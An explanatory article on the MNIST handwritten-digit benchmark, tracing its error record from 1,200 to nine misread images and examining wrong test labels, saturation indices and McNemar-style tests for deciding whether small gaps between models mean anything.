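# Benchmark saturation on MNIST: how to compare models when nearly all are almost perfect

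## What MNIST is and how its error rate fell to about ten images in 10,000

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled with its digit, from 0 to 9. Machine learning researchers have used it since the 1990s to test programs that recognise images. The name stands for Modified NIST, after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gathered the handwriting. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges made the set from NIST's material, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In 1998 a simple method misread 1,200 of the 10,000 test images, and the best published result, from August 2020, is nine errors.

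### The basic terms

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For MNIST the input is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 numbers between 0 (white) and 255 (black), and the list is the ten digits. The simplest classifier that does at all well is a linear one. For every digit *k* it holds one weight for each pixel and one constant, and from these it computes a score:

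$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{784} w_{k,j}\,x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the darkness of pixel *j*, $w_{k,j}$ is the weight that digit *k* gives to that pixel, and $b_k$ is the constant. The classifier outputs the digit with the highest score. It has 7,850 weights and constants in total.

Training searches for good values of those weights. The program labels images whose digit is already known, measures how far its scores are from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. A neural network has several layers of such weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them, which lets it draw curved boundaries between the digits. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) tested all 45 pairs of digits and found seven, including 3 and 5, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9, that no flat boundary can separate in the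 training images, so no linear classifier can label the whole training set correctly, however long it trains. The networks that do best on MNIST are mostly convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a stroke produces the same response wherever it lies.

A network normally starts from random weights, and one complete training from those weights to the finished network is called a run. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Everything else that defines the training (architecture, data, settings) is the training recipe. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different networks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained the same network five times on the digits in their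 original proportions, and the five resulting networks misread 52, 44, 40, 53 and 46 test images.

Those counts come from the test set, the images that researchers keep out of training and use only to measure a model. A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so its score on them is a poor measure of how well it will classify new handwriting. The error rate is the share of test images that a model labels wrongly. With 10,000 test images, each error adds 0.01 percentage points to that rate. Many papers instead report accuracy, which is 100% minus the error rate, so an accuracy of 99.91% means nine errors.

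### How the set came about

NIST had published its digits in two parts. Census Bureau employees wrote the part meant for training, and 500 high school students, whose digits were much harder to read, wrote the part meant for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database*, the web page from which they distributed the set, that this division was a poor basis for experiments because a sound conclusion should not depend on which part is used for training and which for testing.

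MNIST's makers mixed digits written by students and Census employees. They divided the students into two groups of 250, each with nearly 30,000 images, and put one group's digits into a new training set and the other's into a new test set. Then they filled each set to 60,000 images with digits from Census employees, taking care that no writer appeared in both sets. They cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because computers of the time handled large files slowly, as Yadav and Bottou (2019) suggest in *Cold Case*. The other 50,000 images disappeared until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them.

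NIST's images were pure black and white. LeCun and his co-workers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions, which left grey pixels along the edges. They then placed the digit with its centre of mass in the middle of a 28 by 28 field, but Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error that puts the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set, so anyone who prepares their own images for an MNIST model has to reproduce the error.

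The reconstruction also settled who wrote the test images. The first 5,001 are a random selection from the digits of 250 students, about 20 from each. The other 4,999 come from only 48 Census employees, about 104 from each, because NIST stored the Census digits writer by writer and the makers of MNIST took an unbroken stretch of them. LeCun and colleagues say the Census digits come first, but Yadav and Bottou have better evidence because they matched the MNIST images to NIST's originals one at a time. They add that the Census half is so clean that it contributes little to the total error. Differences between good models therefore come mostly from the 5,001 student images.

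### From 1,200 errors to nine

LeCun and colleagues kept a table of results on the MNIST page until 2012, and its oldest rows come from a 1998 paper by LeCun and other co-authors. A linear classifier misread 1,200 test images, or 840 if the digits' slant was removed first. A method that found the most similar training images and copied their label misread 500. The convolutional network LeNet-5 misread 95. When the researchers added randomly shifted, scaled and skewed copies of the training images, a technique now known as data augmentation, the same network misread 80. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, also misread 80 when trained with distorted copies.

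Better distortions accounted for much of the next advance. In 2003 Patrice Simard and co-workers at Microsoft gave every training image a fresh, smooth, random warp each time the network saw it, which amounted to about a thousand variants of each original. Their convolutional network misread 42 images. Keysers (2006), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, lists one other system at the same level, a support vector machine from Hitachi. (The MNIST page prints Simard's figure as 0.4%, which rounds away two images. That was harmless in 2003, but two images is twice the margin of the latest record.)

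Keysers then compared the mistakes of four leading systems, including Simard's, and found only eight test images that all four got wrong. He calculated that a majority vote among the four would have made 35 errors, compared with 42 for the best single system. The vote was hypothetical, since for two of the systems he knew only whether each answer was right or wrong, but it anticipated the ensembles that set later records. An ensemble combines the predictions of several trained networks, usually by majority vote or averaging. If the networks make different mistakes, they outvote one another's errors.

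Graphics cards made large ensembles practical. According to *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011), nobody outside their group had made a substantial improvement in the previous seven years. The group had first reached 35 errors with a single deep, non-convolutional network, then 31 with an ensemble of such networks. An ensemble of seven convolutional networks made 27 errors. In 2012 the group averaged 35 convolutional networks, five for each of seven versions of the data with different digit widths, and got 23 errors.

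A year later, *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) reported 21 errors from a vote of five networks. DropConnect switches off a random selection of connections for each training example to discourage memorising. The same five-network vote without DropConnect also made 21 errors, so the record itself is not evidence that DropConnect helps.

Later systems were more elaborate. Loquercio, Della Torre and Buscema (2017), in *Computational Eco-Systems for Handwritten Digits Recognition*, trained seven convolutional networks and fed the outputs of inner layers from four of them to 50 classifiers of other kinds. Their best combination used 11 of the 57 classifiers and misread 17 images. They called it the first system to beat people at the task, but the human error rate they assumed, about 0.2% or 20 images, was an estimate. Keysers had pointed out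 that nobody had measured it on the whole test set. Alvear Sandoval, Sancho Gomez and Figueiras Vidal (2019), in *On improving CNNs performance*, combined convolutional networks with networks that learn to restore damaged inputs, and misread 13 images.

Two papers set new records in 2020. In April, Tabik, Alvear-Sandoval and colleagues (2020) described *MNIST-NET10*, which merged two different ensembles according to how confident each was in its answer and misclassified ten images. In August, the system in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) misclassified nine. This much simpler system used nine ordinary convolutional networks, three each of three types that differ mainly in the size of their grids of weights. The three networks of each type vote, and then the three types vote. An and colleagues chose the members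 of this combination by their scores on the test set itself.

| Year | System | Error rate | Images misread | Fewer than the row above | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Linear classifier | 12.0% | 1,200 | | LeCun and colleagues |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 with distorted copies | 0.8% | 80 | 1,120 | LeCun and colleagues |
| 2003 | Convolutional network, smooth random warps | 0.42% | 42 | 38 | Keysers |
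| 2010 | Deep plain network | 0.35% | 35 | 7 | Cireşan and colleagues |
| 2011 | Ensemble of 7 convolutional networks | 0.27% | 27 | 8 | LeCun and colleagues |
| 2012 | Ensemble of 35 convolutional networks | 0.23% | 23 | 4 | Cireşan and colleagues |
| 2013 | Ensemble of 5, with or without DropConnect | 0.21% | 21 | 2 | Wan and colleagues |
| 2017 | 11 classifiers of mixed kinds | 0.17% | 17 | 4 | Loquercio and colleagues |
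| 2019 | Convolutional and restoring networks | 0.13% | 13 | 4 | Tabik and colleagues |
| April 2020 | Two merged ensembles | 0.10% | 10 | 3 | Tabik and colleagues |
| August 2020 | Nine networks in a two-stage vote | 0.09% | 9 | 1 | An and colleagues |

The error rates in the table are not directly comparable, because Tabik and colleagues describe the 0.13% as an average, whereas the 0.09% is the best result An and colleagues could find. The table also mixes single networks with ensembles, which hides how little single networks changed in the later years. In 2013, Wan and colleagues' individual DropConnect networks misread 28 images on average. Loquercio and colleagues' best single convolutional network misread 32 in 2017. In 2020, the three types of network that An and colleagues trained averaged between 30 and 33 errors over the last two thirds of training. The record fell from 21 errors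 to nine while a typical member of a record-setting ensemble stayed at about 30, so nearly all the progress came from combining networks. *A Survey of Handwritten Character Recognition with MNIST and EMNIST* (Baldominos, Saez and Isasi, 2019) lists two better single networks, with 23 and 24 errors, but it gives only the best figure from each paper, not the average over runs.

Lists of records need checking against the original papers. The same survey ranks the 2013 result of 21 errors first among those using data augmentation, although it appeared two years after Loquercio's result of 17 errors. It also credits the 21 errors to a single network, when they came from a vote of five. An and colleagues give 99.84% (16 errors) as the highest accuracy before their own, which omits the results of 13 errors in 2019 and ten in April 2020.

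No later result seems to have beaten their record. Hajnal, in a paper dated November 2025, still gives 99.91% as the best published result. The record has stood even though capable models are common. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a wide range of convolutional networks easily make fewer than 50 errors, and the best models fail only on a few pathological images. Some of the images that the 2012 ensemble misclassified had broken or strange strokes, and others had the wrong label.

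A test is saturated when the top models score so close to the best result a sound model could get that their scores no longer reliably show which is better. Wrong labels and unreadable images keep that best result short of perfect. Someone choosing between two MNIST models, one with nine errors and the other with 13, has to decide whether a difference of four errors is a reason to prefer either.

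## Checking whether the test is saturated

MNIST can rank two models only if both fall short of the best score a sound model could get and their scores differ by more than chance would produce. Checking for saturation therefore means first estimating that best score, then measuring the spread of scores among the leading models.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched the test data of ten widely used datasets for wrong labels. They let a program pick the suspects, because paying people to inspect every image would have cost too much. For MNIST they trained a small convolutional network on the training images and then trained it further on parts of the test set, in rotation, so that every test image got a prediction from a network that had not seen it. For an image $x$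 with the label $i$ they computed a margin:

$$m(x) = \hat p(i \mid x) - \max_{j \neq i} \hat p(j \mid x)$$

The margin is the network's probability for the given label minus its highest probability for any other digit. A strongly negative margin means the network gives a different digit a much higher probability. They estimated from the same predictions that about 1% of the labels might be wrong, and took the 100 images with the lowest margins.

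Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then judged all 100 images, five to an image. They answered whether they saw the given label, the network's alternative, both or neither. Northcutt and his co-authors counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five saw it in the image. By that rule, 85 labels were right and 15, or 0.15% of the test set, were wrong. For ten of the 15, a majority agreed on the network's alternative. For three, a majority saw neither digit, and for the last two there was no majority.

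The true number may be higher, since nobody checked the 9,900 images that the program did not flag. It may also be lower, since corrections were sometimes wrong even when all five workers agreed on them, as Northcutt and colleagues concede.

A smaller figure also circulates, that MNIST has at least four wrong labels. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (Müller and Markert, 2019) is the source, and it presents the four images as examples, not as a full count. All four are in the training set, so they don't affect the highest accuracy a model can reach on the test set. Müller and Markert used a similar method. They trained a network, ranked the images by how low a probability it gave their labels, and inspected those with the lowest. This works well on random errors. When they deliberately changed 3% of MNIST's labels, every image in the most suspicious 2% was one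 they had changed. They recommend retesting the best MNIST systems on cleaned data, because the error rates of those systems are already below the estimated share of wrong labels.

### What 15 wrong labels do to a score of 99.91%

A perfect reader, who always names the digit that is really in the image, would be marked wrong on every mislabeled image. With 15 wrong labels, this reader would score 9,985 out of 10,000, or 99.85%.

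The record-holding ensemble has nine errors, meaning it disagrees with nine of the test set's labels. Even if all nine are among the 15 wrong labels, the ensemble received credit for six wrong answers. In general, a model with $e$ errors on a test set with $w$ wrong labels matches at least $w - e of the wrong labels$. It matches more if any of its errors are on correctly labelled images. If all nine of the ensemble's errors are on such images, it matched all 15 wrong labels.

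How far this argument goes depends on which of the 15 labels one accepts as wrong.

| Labels counted as wrong | Number | Perfect reader's accuracy | Wrong labels that a nine-error model must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers agreed on another digit | 10 | 99.90% | At least 1 |
| The above, and images where workers saw neither digit | 13 | 99.87% | At least 4 |
| All that failed the check | 15 | 99.85% | At least 6 |

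The record is better than a perfect reader's score in every row. On the full count, the 2017 system scored 17 errors, two more than a perfect reader would, and later systems scored fewer than a perfect reader, with 13, ten and nine. A model can only beat a perfect reader's score by matching labels that are wrong.

That can happen in several ways. The image may resemble its wrong label. The training labels come from the same source and may contain the same kinds of mistake, which a network can learn. And whoever picks an ensemble by its test score, as An and colleagues did, will tend to pick one that happens to match more of the wrong labels. Evidence that networks learn labelling mistakes comes from two collections of photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Northcutt and colleagues found that on the wrongly labelled images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller networks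 did, but matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the models' ranking over the whole test set. On MNIST it could still change the ranking, because the leading models differ by fewer images than there are wrong labels.

A small calculation shows how easily the order could turn. Take the ten images with an agreed correction, and suppose that a model disagrees with $k$ of their ten wrong labels, giving the right digit each time. After the correction those $k$ errors disappear, and the $10 - k$ wrong labels that the model had matched become errors:

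$$e_{\text{corrected}} = e - k + (10 - k) = e + 10 - 2k$$

A model with nine errors on the original labels and $k = 3$ has 13 on the corrected labels, while a model with 13 original errors and $k = 8$ has seven. These values of $k$ are invented, but anyone who has both models can find the real ones, since Northcutt and his co-authors have published their corrections. Their measure, corrected accuracy, uses the new label where the workers agreed on one and drops the image where they did not. For MNIST, this changes ten labels and drops five images, leaving 9,995. With so few errors per model, it is also practical to inspect each one by eye, and a comparison at this level should include that.

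### Digits that nobody can read for certain

Some test images have no label that a reader could be sure of. Keysers points to digits that could be a 3 or a 5, a 4 or a 9, or an 8 or a 9. One of the eight images that all four of his systems misclassified is labeled 9, but he remarks that one might prefer a classifier that reads it as a 4, which the test would count as an error.

Statisticians call the error that remains for the best possible classifier the Bayes error. For a fixed set of $n$ images its expected value is

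$$E_{\min} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - \max_k P(k \mid x_i)\right)$$

where $P(k \mid x_i)$ is the probability that a person who produced the image $x_i$ meant the digit $k$. A clear digit adds nothing to the sum. An image that is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9 adds one half, because the best possible reader can only guess. If MNIST had ten such images, that reader would expect five errors on them, and two equally perfect readers guessing independently would typically differ by about two. The last improvement of the record was one image. The number ten is only an illustration, since there seems to be no reliable count of these images.

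*APAC* (Sato, Nishimura and Yokoi, 2015) gives some idea of how close the hard cases are. A single convolutional network, which classified each test image by combining its outputs for 16,384 distorted copies, made 23 errors, but only one when allowed two guesses per image. The paper's best non-convolutional network made 26 errors, and with two guesses it failed only on that same image.

In 22 of the 23 errors, the official label was the convolutional network's second choice. This fits Keysers's account of ambiguous digits but supports it only weakly, because a network that misreads a clear digit will also often rank the right answer second. The result is better evidence about the 15 labels that Mechanical Turk workers rejected. The network ranked the official label first or second on every test image but one, and so on at least 14 of those 15. If those labels were clerical slips, such as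 a clear 1 labeled 6, the network would rarely rank them so high, so most of the 15 are probably disputes over bad handwriting. A very good reader might agree with the official label in some of them, which makes the 99.85% ceiling uncertain by a few images, about as many as separate the leading models.

### How accurately people read the digits

Keysers attributes the estimate of about 0.2% for human error on MNIST to earlier work at AT&T. The estimate is not based on the whole test set, so it is weak evidence for comparing humans with models that make 9 to 17 errors.

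Another human error rate, 2.5%, is often quoted next to MNIST but comes from a different dataset, 2,007 test images of digits from US mail envelopes. Simard, Le Cun and Denker reported it in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), after two members of their group labelled the images by hand. Scoring one person's labels against the other's also gave 2.5%. They warned that this test was extremely difficult, and that methods with less than 0.5% error on other digit tasks barely got under 4% on it. They also compared people with machines on NIST's digits, but gave the human result only as a bar in a chart.

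The postal digits show how much a human error rate depends on the method. Chaaban and Scheessele (2007), in *Human Performance on the USPS Database*, paid four students to identify all 2,007 images on a screen, in random order, over three sessions. Three students made 47 errors each and the fourth made 65, an average of 2.57%. An earlier experiment with the same images found 1.51%, but its participants worked from printed sheets of about 120 digits and could compare a doubtful digit with its neighbours. Chaaban and Scheessele could not obtain a copy of a 1991 technical report that gave 2.5%, even from its authors.

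Four of the postal test labels are wrong. When Chaaban and Scheessele removed those images, the students' average error fell to 2.37%, but their counts of correct answers stayed the same. Every student had therefore disagreed with all four wrong labels, as a perfect reader would. If all 15 rejected MNIST labels are wrong, a model with nine errors on MNIST agrees with at least six wrong labels. Its lower error rate is poor evidence that it reads digits better than a careful person.

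### Measuring the spread at the top

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. They leave human performance out of the definition, arguing that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and that a benchmark can still separate models after they pass human level. If the top models are statistically indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. The models may then be stuck for a reason that a better method could remove.

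To measure how alike the top models are, they compute an index from the five best scores. They chose five because most of the benchmarks they studied had scores for about five to seven recent, capable models. Let $s_1$ be the best accuracy and $s_5$ the fifth best, both written as fractions. The calculation begins with the standard error, the typical amount by which a score would vary if someone drew a new test set of the same size:

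$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{\alpha}$$

The denominator in the textbook formula is $n$, the number of test items. Akhtar and her co-authors replace it with an effective size, $n$ to the power $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default, giving the square root of $n$. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the full $n$, the largest would have had standard errors so small that they would hardly ever have counted as saturated.

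The next step combines the standard errors of the first and fifth scores, and then divides the gap between the scores by the result:

$$SE_\Delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}$$

$R$ is the normalised range, the gap in units of its own uncertainty. If $R$ is no more than 1.96, the gap fails the usual 95% test and the top models count as statistically alike. Finally, a formula turns $R$ into an index between 0 and 1:

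$$S = \exp(-R^2)$$

A gap of zero gives an index of 1, and the index falls quickly as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five bins. The last column follows from the formula.

| Saturation | Index $S$ | Corresponding $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | Up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
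| Very low | Below 0.01 | Above 2.15 |

### The index for MNIST

For example, five models might have error rates of 0.09, 0.10, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.17%, about the level of the best published ensembles. The formula uses only the first and last models, whose accuracies are 0.9991 and 0.9983, so the gap is 0.0008, or eight images. The products $s(1-s)$ are 0.000899 and 0.001697, which sum to 0.002596.

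With the default $\alpha$ of 0.5, the 10,000 test images count as 100. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.002596/100, which is 0.0051. $R$ is then 0.0008/0.0051, or 0.157, and the index is 0.98. With $\alpha$ set to 1, all 10,000 images count, so the standard error falls to 0.00051, $R$ rises to 1.57, and the index is much lower.

| | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
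| Effective number of images | 100 | 10,000 |
| Gap between first and fifth | 8 images | 8 images |
| Standard error of the gap | 51 images | 5.1 images |
| $R$ | 0.157 | 1.57 |
| Index | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Saturation | Very high | Low |
| Does the gap pass the 95% test? | No | No |

The same five scores give very high saturation under one setting and low saturation under the other, and the gap is too small to count as real under both. Saturation differs this much because a hundred times as many effective images make $R$ ten times as large, and the formula squares $R$, so the exponent grows a hundredfold, from 0.025 to 2.5.

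The last row of the table shows a flaw in the bins. A gap that just reaches the 95% threshold, $R = 1.96$, gives an index of 0.02. Any higher index means that the 95% test cannot separate the models, yet most of the range from 0.02 to 0.3 is labeled "low saturation". Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions and one of the study's own cases, has an index of 0.22. Akhtar and her co-authors describe it as retaining strong discriminative power, but its $R$ is 1.23, which fails their own criterion.

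When $\alpha$ is 1, chance alone can produce a low index. Suppose five models were equally good, with 12 or 13 expected errors each, and their errors were independent. The best and worst scores would differ by about 2.33 standard deviations on average, or roughly eight images, which is the gap in the example. That average gap corresponds to $R = 1.64$ and an index of 0.07, so the five models would typically land in the "low" bin.

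The default setting avoids that mistake but makes a larger one in the other direction. It assigns the record of nine errors an uncertainty of 30 images, while the textbook formula gives three. If the best model still had nine errors, the fifth could have 57 and MNIST would remain in the "high" bin. Yet that gap of 48 images is nearly six times its real standard error, so the test easily separates the two models. Since saturation always depends on which models are being compared, MNIST is not saturated for this pair.

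Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive the index is to these choices. Changing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1 left the order of their benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. They add that most moved to a neighbouring bin, whereas MNIST moves three bins. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking many benchmarks of different sizes but poor for judging a single one. For MNIST alone, it is better to set $\alpha$ to 1, ignore the bins and compare $R$ with 1.96. This comparison is still rough, because the formula treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of images. A paired test, which compares two models image by image, makes better use of the data.

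The index also has no term for the ceiling. Akhtar and her co-authors use the best observed score as a stand-in for it, so a high index can mean either saturation or stagnation. The five best individual systems that Keysers listed in 2006 had error rates of 0.42, 0.42, 0.54, 0.54 and 0.56%. With the default setting their index is 0.98, the same as for the current leaders. Yet the 2006 systems were well short of the ceiling, since the record later fell from 42 errors to nine. The evidence that the current leaders have reached the ceiling, or passed it, comes from the wrong labels.

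### Which benchmarks become saturated

Akhtar and her co-authors applied the default index to 60 text benchmarks for language models, which do not include MNIST. They drew mainly on benchmarks that large developers used in their reports between 2022 and 2025, and 23 researchers recorded the properties of each one. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60, and at least 0.9 for 14.

Age and test size had the most consistent association with saturation in a statistical model that included all the properties. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though this difference is not statistically significant by itself. The study's favoured explanation is that the longer a test stays fixed, the more developers tune their models to it. The data are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it.

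Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect if more items allow finer distinctions, but some of this association is built into the index. If the gap between two models stays the same, a larger $n$ reduces the standard error, which raises $R$ and lowers the index. Size also offers only limited protection against saturation. MNIST's test set of 10,000 images is large by the standards of the field, yet the leading models' scores differ by only a few images.

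Keeping the test data private made no visible difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. It also didn't matter whether models chose from given answers or wrote their own. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, which suggests that difficult, carefully made questions last longer.

Two of the study's cases show why it matters how close the scores are to the ceiling. On Math-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, the index is even higher, at 0.99, but the top models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues read the LiveBench result as stagnation, with about a fifth of the score still to gain.

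### Saturated and solved

Akhtar and colleagues say that a task can count as solved if the benchmark is a valid measure of some ability and the top models converge near its ceiling. But saturation is a problem when scores bunch together because the test is too coarse or too narrow to detect differences that matter in use.

There is a good case that MNIST's narrow task, reading a single, centred digit from a clean image of American handwriting, is solved. The best models make fewer errors than there are disputed labels, and the remaining errors are largely disagreements over how to read a few badly written digits.

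*Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) describes new benchmarks made from NIST's digits, in which all the digits of a number come from the same writer, as they do in a ZIP code, the amount on a cheque or the time of an appointment. Classifiers that do well on isolated digits can do poorly on these numbers, partly because one misread digit makes the whole number wrong. A model that misreads 0.09% of digits would get about one five-digit ZIP code in 220 wrong if its errors were independent. A model can also gain an advantage by using the writer's habits across the whole number, which MNIST can't measure because its digits are isolated.

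## Testing whether a small gap is more than chance

Suppose model A misreads 25 of the 10,000 test images and model B misreads 20. B is certainly better on those images, but someone choosing between the models wants to know which would make fewer errors on new digits collected in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for people who test language models, treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. A second draw would have given different counts, perhaps in A's favour. A significance test measures how likely two equally good models would be to differ by at least five errors by chance. It compares two already trained networks, so it doesn't include the additional variation from retraining them with new seeds.

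### The interval for one error rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true error rate in 95% of repeated draws of the test set. The usual method is the Wald formula. For $k$ errors on $n$ images, with $\hat e = k/n$, it gives

$$\hat e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}}$$

Yadav and Bottou use the normal-approximation interval for their MNIST results, though they acknowledge that the approximation is imperfect. At an error rate of 1% on 10,000 test images, the 95% interval is 100 errors plus or minus 20, which is reasonable. For nine errors it is 3.1 to 14.9, and for three errors the lower limit is negative. For zero errors the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the model's true error rate is zero.

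The Wald formula estimates the spread from the same error count whose reliability is in doubt, so a model that makes too few errors by luck also gets too narrow an interval. If the true rate is nine errors in 10,000, the interval contains it in 94% of draws. The whole interval lies below the true rate in about 5.5% of draws, making the model look better than it is, and lies above the true rate in only 0.5%. If the true rate is three in 10,000, the interval misses it in one draw out of five.

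Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) make the same complaint about tests of language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald formula.) In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of items, which would cover MNIST, but the number of errors matters more than the number of images. A rule of thumb in 37steps' *error in error* is better suited to MNIST. It treats the approximation as adequate when the expected number of errors is at least ten, and the record holder is just short of that.

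The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, avoids the approximation. Its lower limit is the error rate at which $k$ or more errors would have a probability of just 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}e_{\text{low}}^{\,j}(1-e_{\text{low}})^{n-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}e_{\text{high}}^{\,j}(1-e_{\text{high}})^{n-j}=0.025$$

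For nine errors the limits are 0.041% and 0.171%. The exact interval is somewhat wider than it needs to be, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which computes the spread from each candidate error rate and not from the observed one. With $z = 1.96$ it is

$$\frac{\hat e + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm \frac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4n\hat e(1-\hat e)+z^2}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

All three methods are a line or two of code. Their limits for 10,000 images, in numbers of errors, are as follows.

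| Errors observed | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 9 | 3.1 to 14.9 | 4.7 to 17.1 | 4.1 to 17.1 |
| 20 | 11.2 to 28.8 | 13.0 to 30.9 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| 25 | 15.2 to 34.8 | 16.9 to 36.9 | 16.2 to 36.9 |

The intervals for 20 and 25 errors overlap over most of their length, but that doesn't settle the comparison. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, points out that separate intervals ignore the correlation between models. Both MNIST models are tested on the same images, so an illegible 4 makes an error more likely for both.

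### McNemar's test

Every test image falls into one of four groups: both models read it correctly, only A misreads it ($b$ images), only B misreads it ($c$ images), or both misread it ($d$ images). A's errors number $b + d$ and B's number $c + d$, so the gap is

$$(b+d)-(c+d)=b-c$$

The shared errors cancel, so all the evidence about which model is better comes from the $b + c$ discordant images, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models have the same true error rate, a discordant image is as likely to be A's error as B's. Given $m = b + c$ discordant images, the number that A misreads then behaves like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a fair coin.

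This is McNemar's test, published in 1947. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the coin is fair. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a comparison of language models that write code, uses the exact version. For unequal $b$ and $c$ it comes to

$$p = 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{m}{j}\frac{1}{2^m}$$

The factor of 2 makes the test two-sided, so that it counts uneven splits in either direction. For large $m$ one can use the normal approximation instead. The number of heads has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}/2$, so the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m}$, and one compares

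$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

with 1.96. The more familiar chi-square form of the test is $z^2$.

Pairing the results by image can greatly change the p-value. Yadav and Bottou give the example of two classifiers with 200 and 170 errors, where the first alone misreads 40 images and the second alone misreads 10. Treating the scores as if they came from separate test sets gives the gap of 30 errors a standard error of 19 and a p-value of 0.12. The exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.00002.

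For models A and B, with 25 and 20 errors, the result depends on how many errors they share.

| Errors in common | Only A misreads | Only B misreads | Exact two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 0.55 |

If the models share 15 errors, equally good models would produce a split this uneven about 30% of the time. Even in the top row, where A misclassifies every image that B does, the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A gap of five errors can therefore never reach significance in this test. The smallest gap that can is six errors, when the split is 6 to 0 (p = 0.031). The gap has to be larger when more images are discordant. It must be at least nine errors for 15 discordant images (12 to 3) and 12 errors for 30 (21 to 9).

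By the same arithmetic, a model with nine errors is not significantly better than one with 13. Even the most favorable split, 4 to 0, gives a p-value of 0.125. To be significantly better than the nine-error ensemble, a new model could make at most three errors. If all 15 of the disputed test labels are wrong, a model with three errors must have matched at least 12 wrong labels, so a significant result would be a reason to suspect the model.

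### Which version of the test to use

The exact test has a weakness of its own. With few discordant images the possible p-values are far apart, so the test raises fewer false alarms than the 5% it allows, and it misses more real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared it with several alternatives and favoured a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For unequal counts this means subtracting the probability of the smaller count from the exact p-value:

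$$p_{\text{mid}} = p - \binom{m}{\min(b,c)}\frac{1}{2^m}$$

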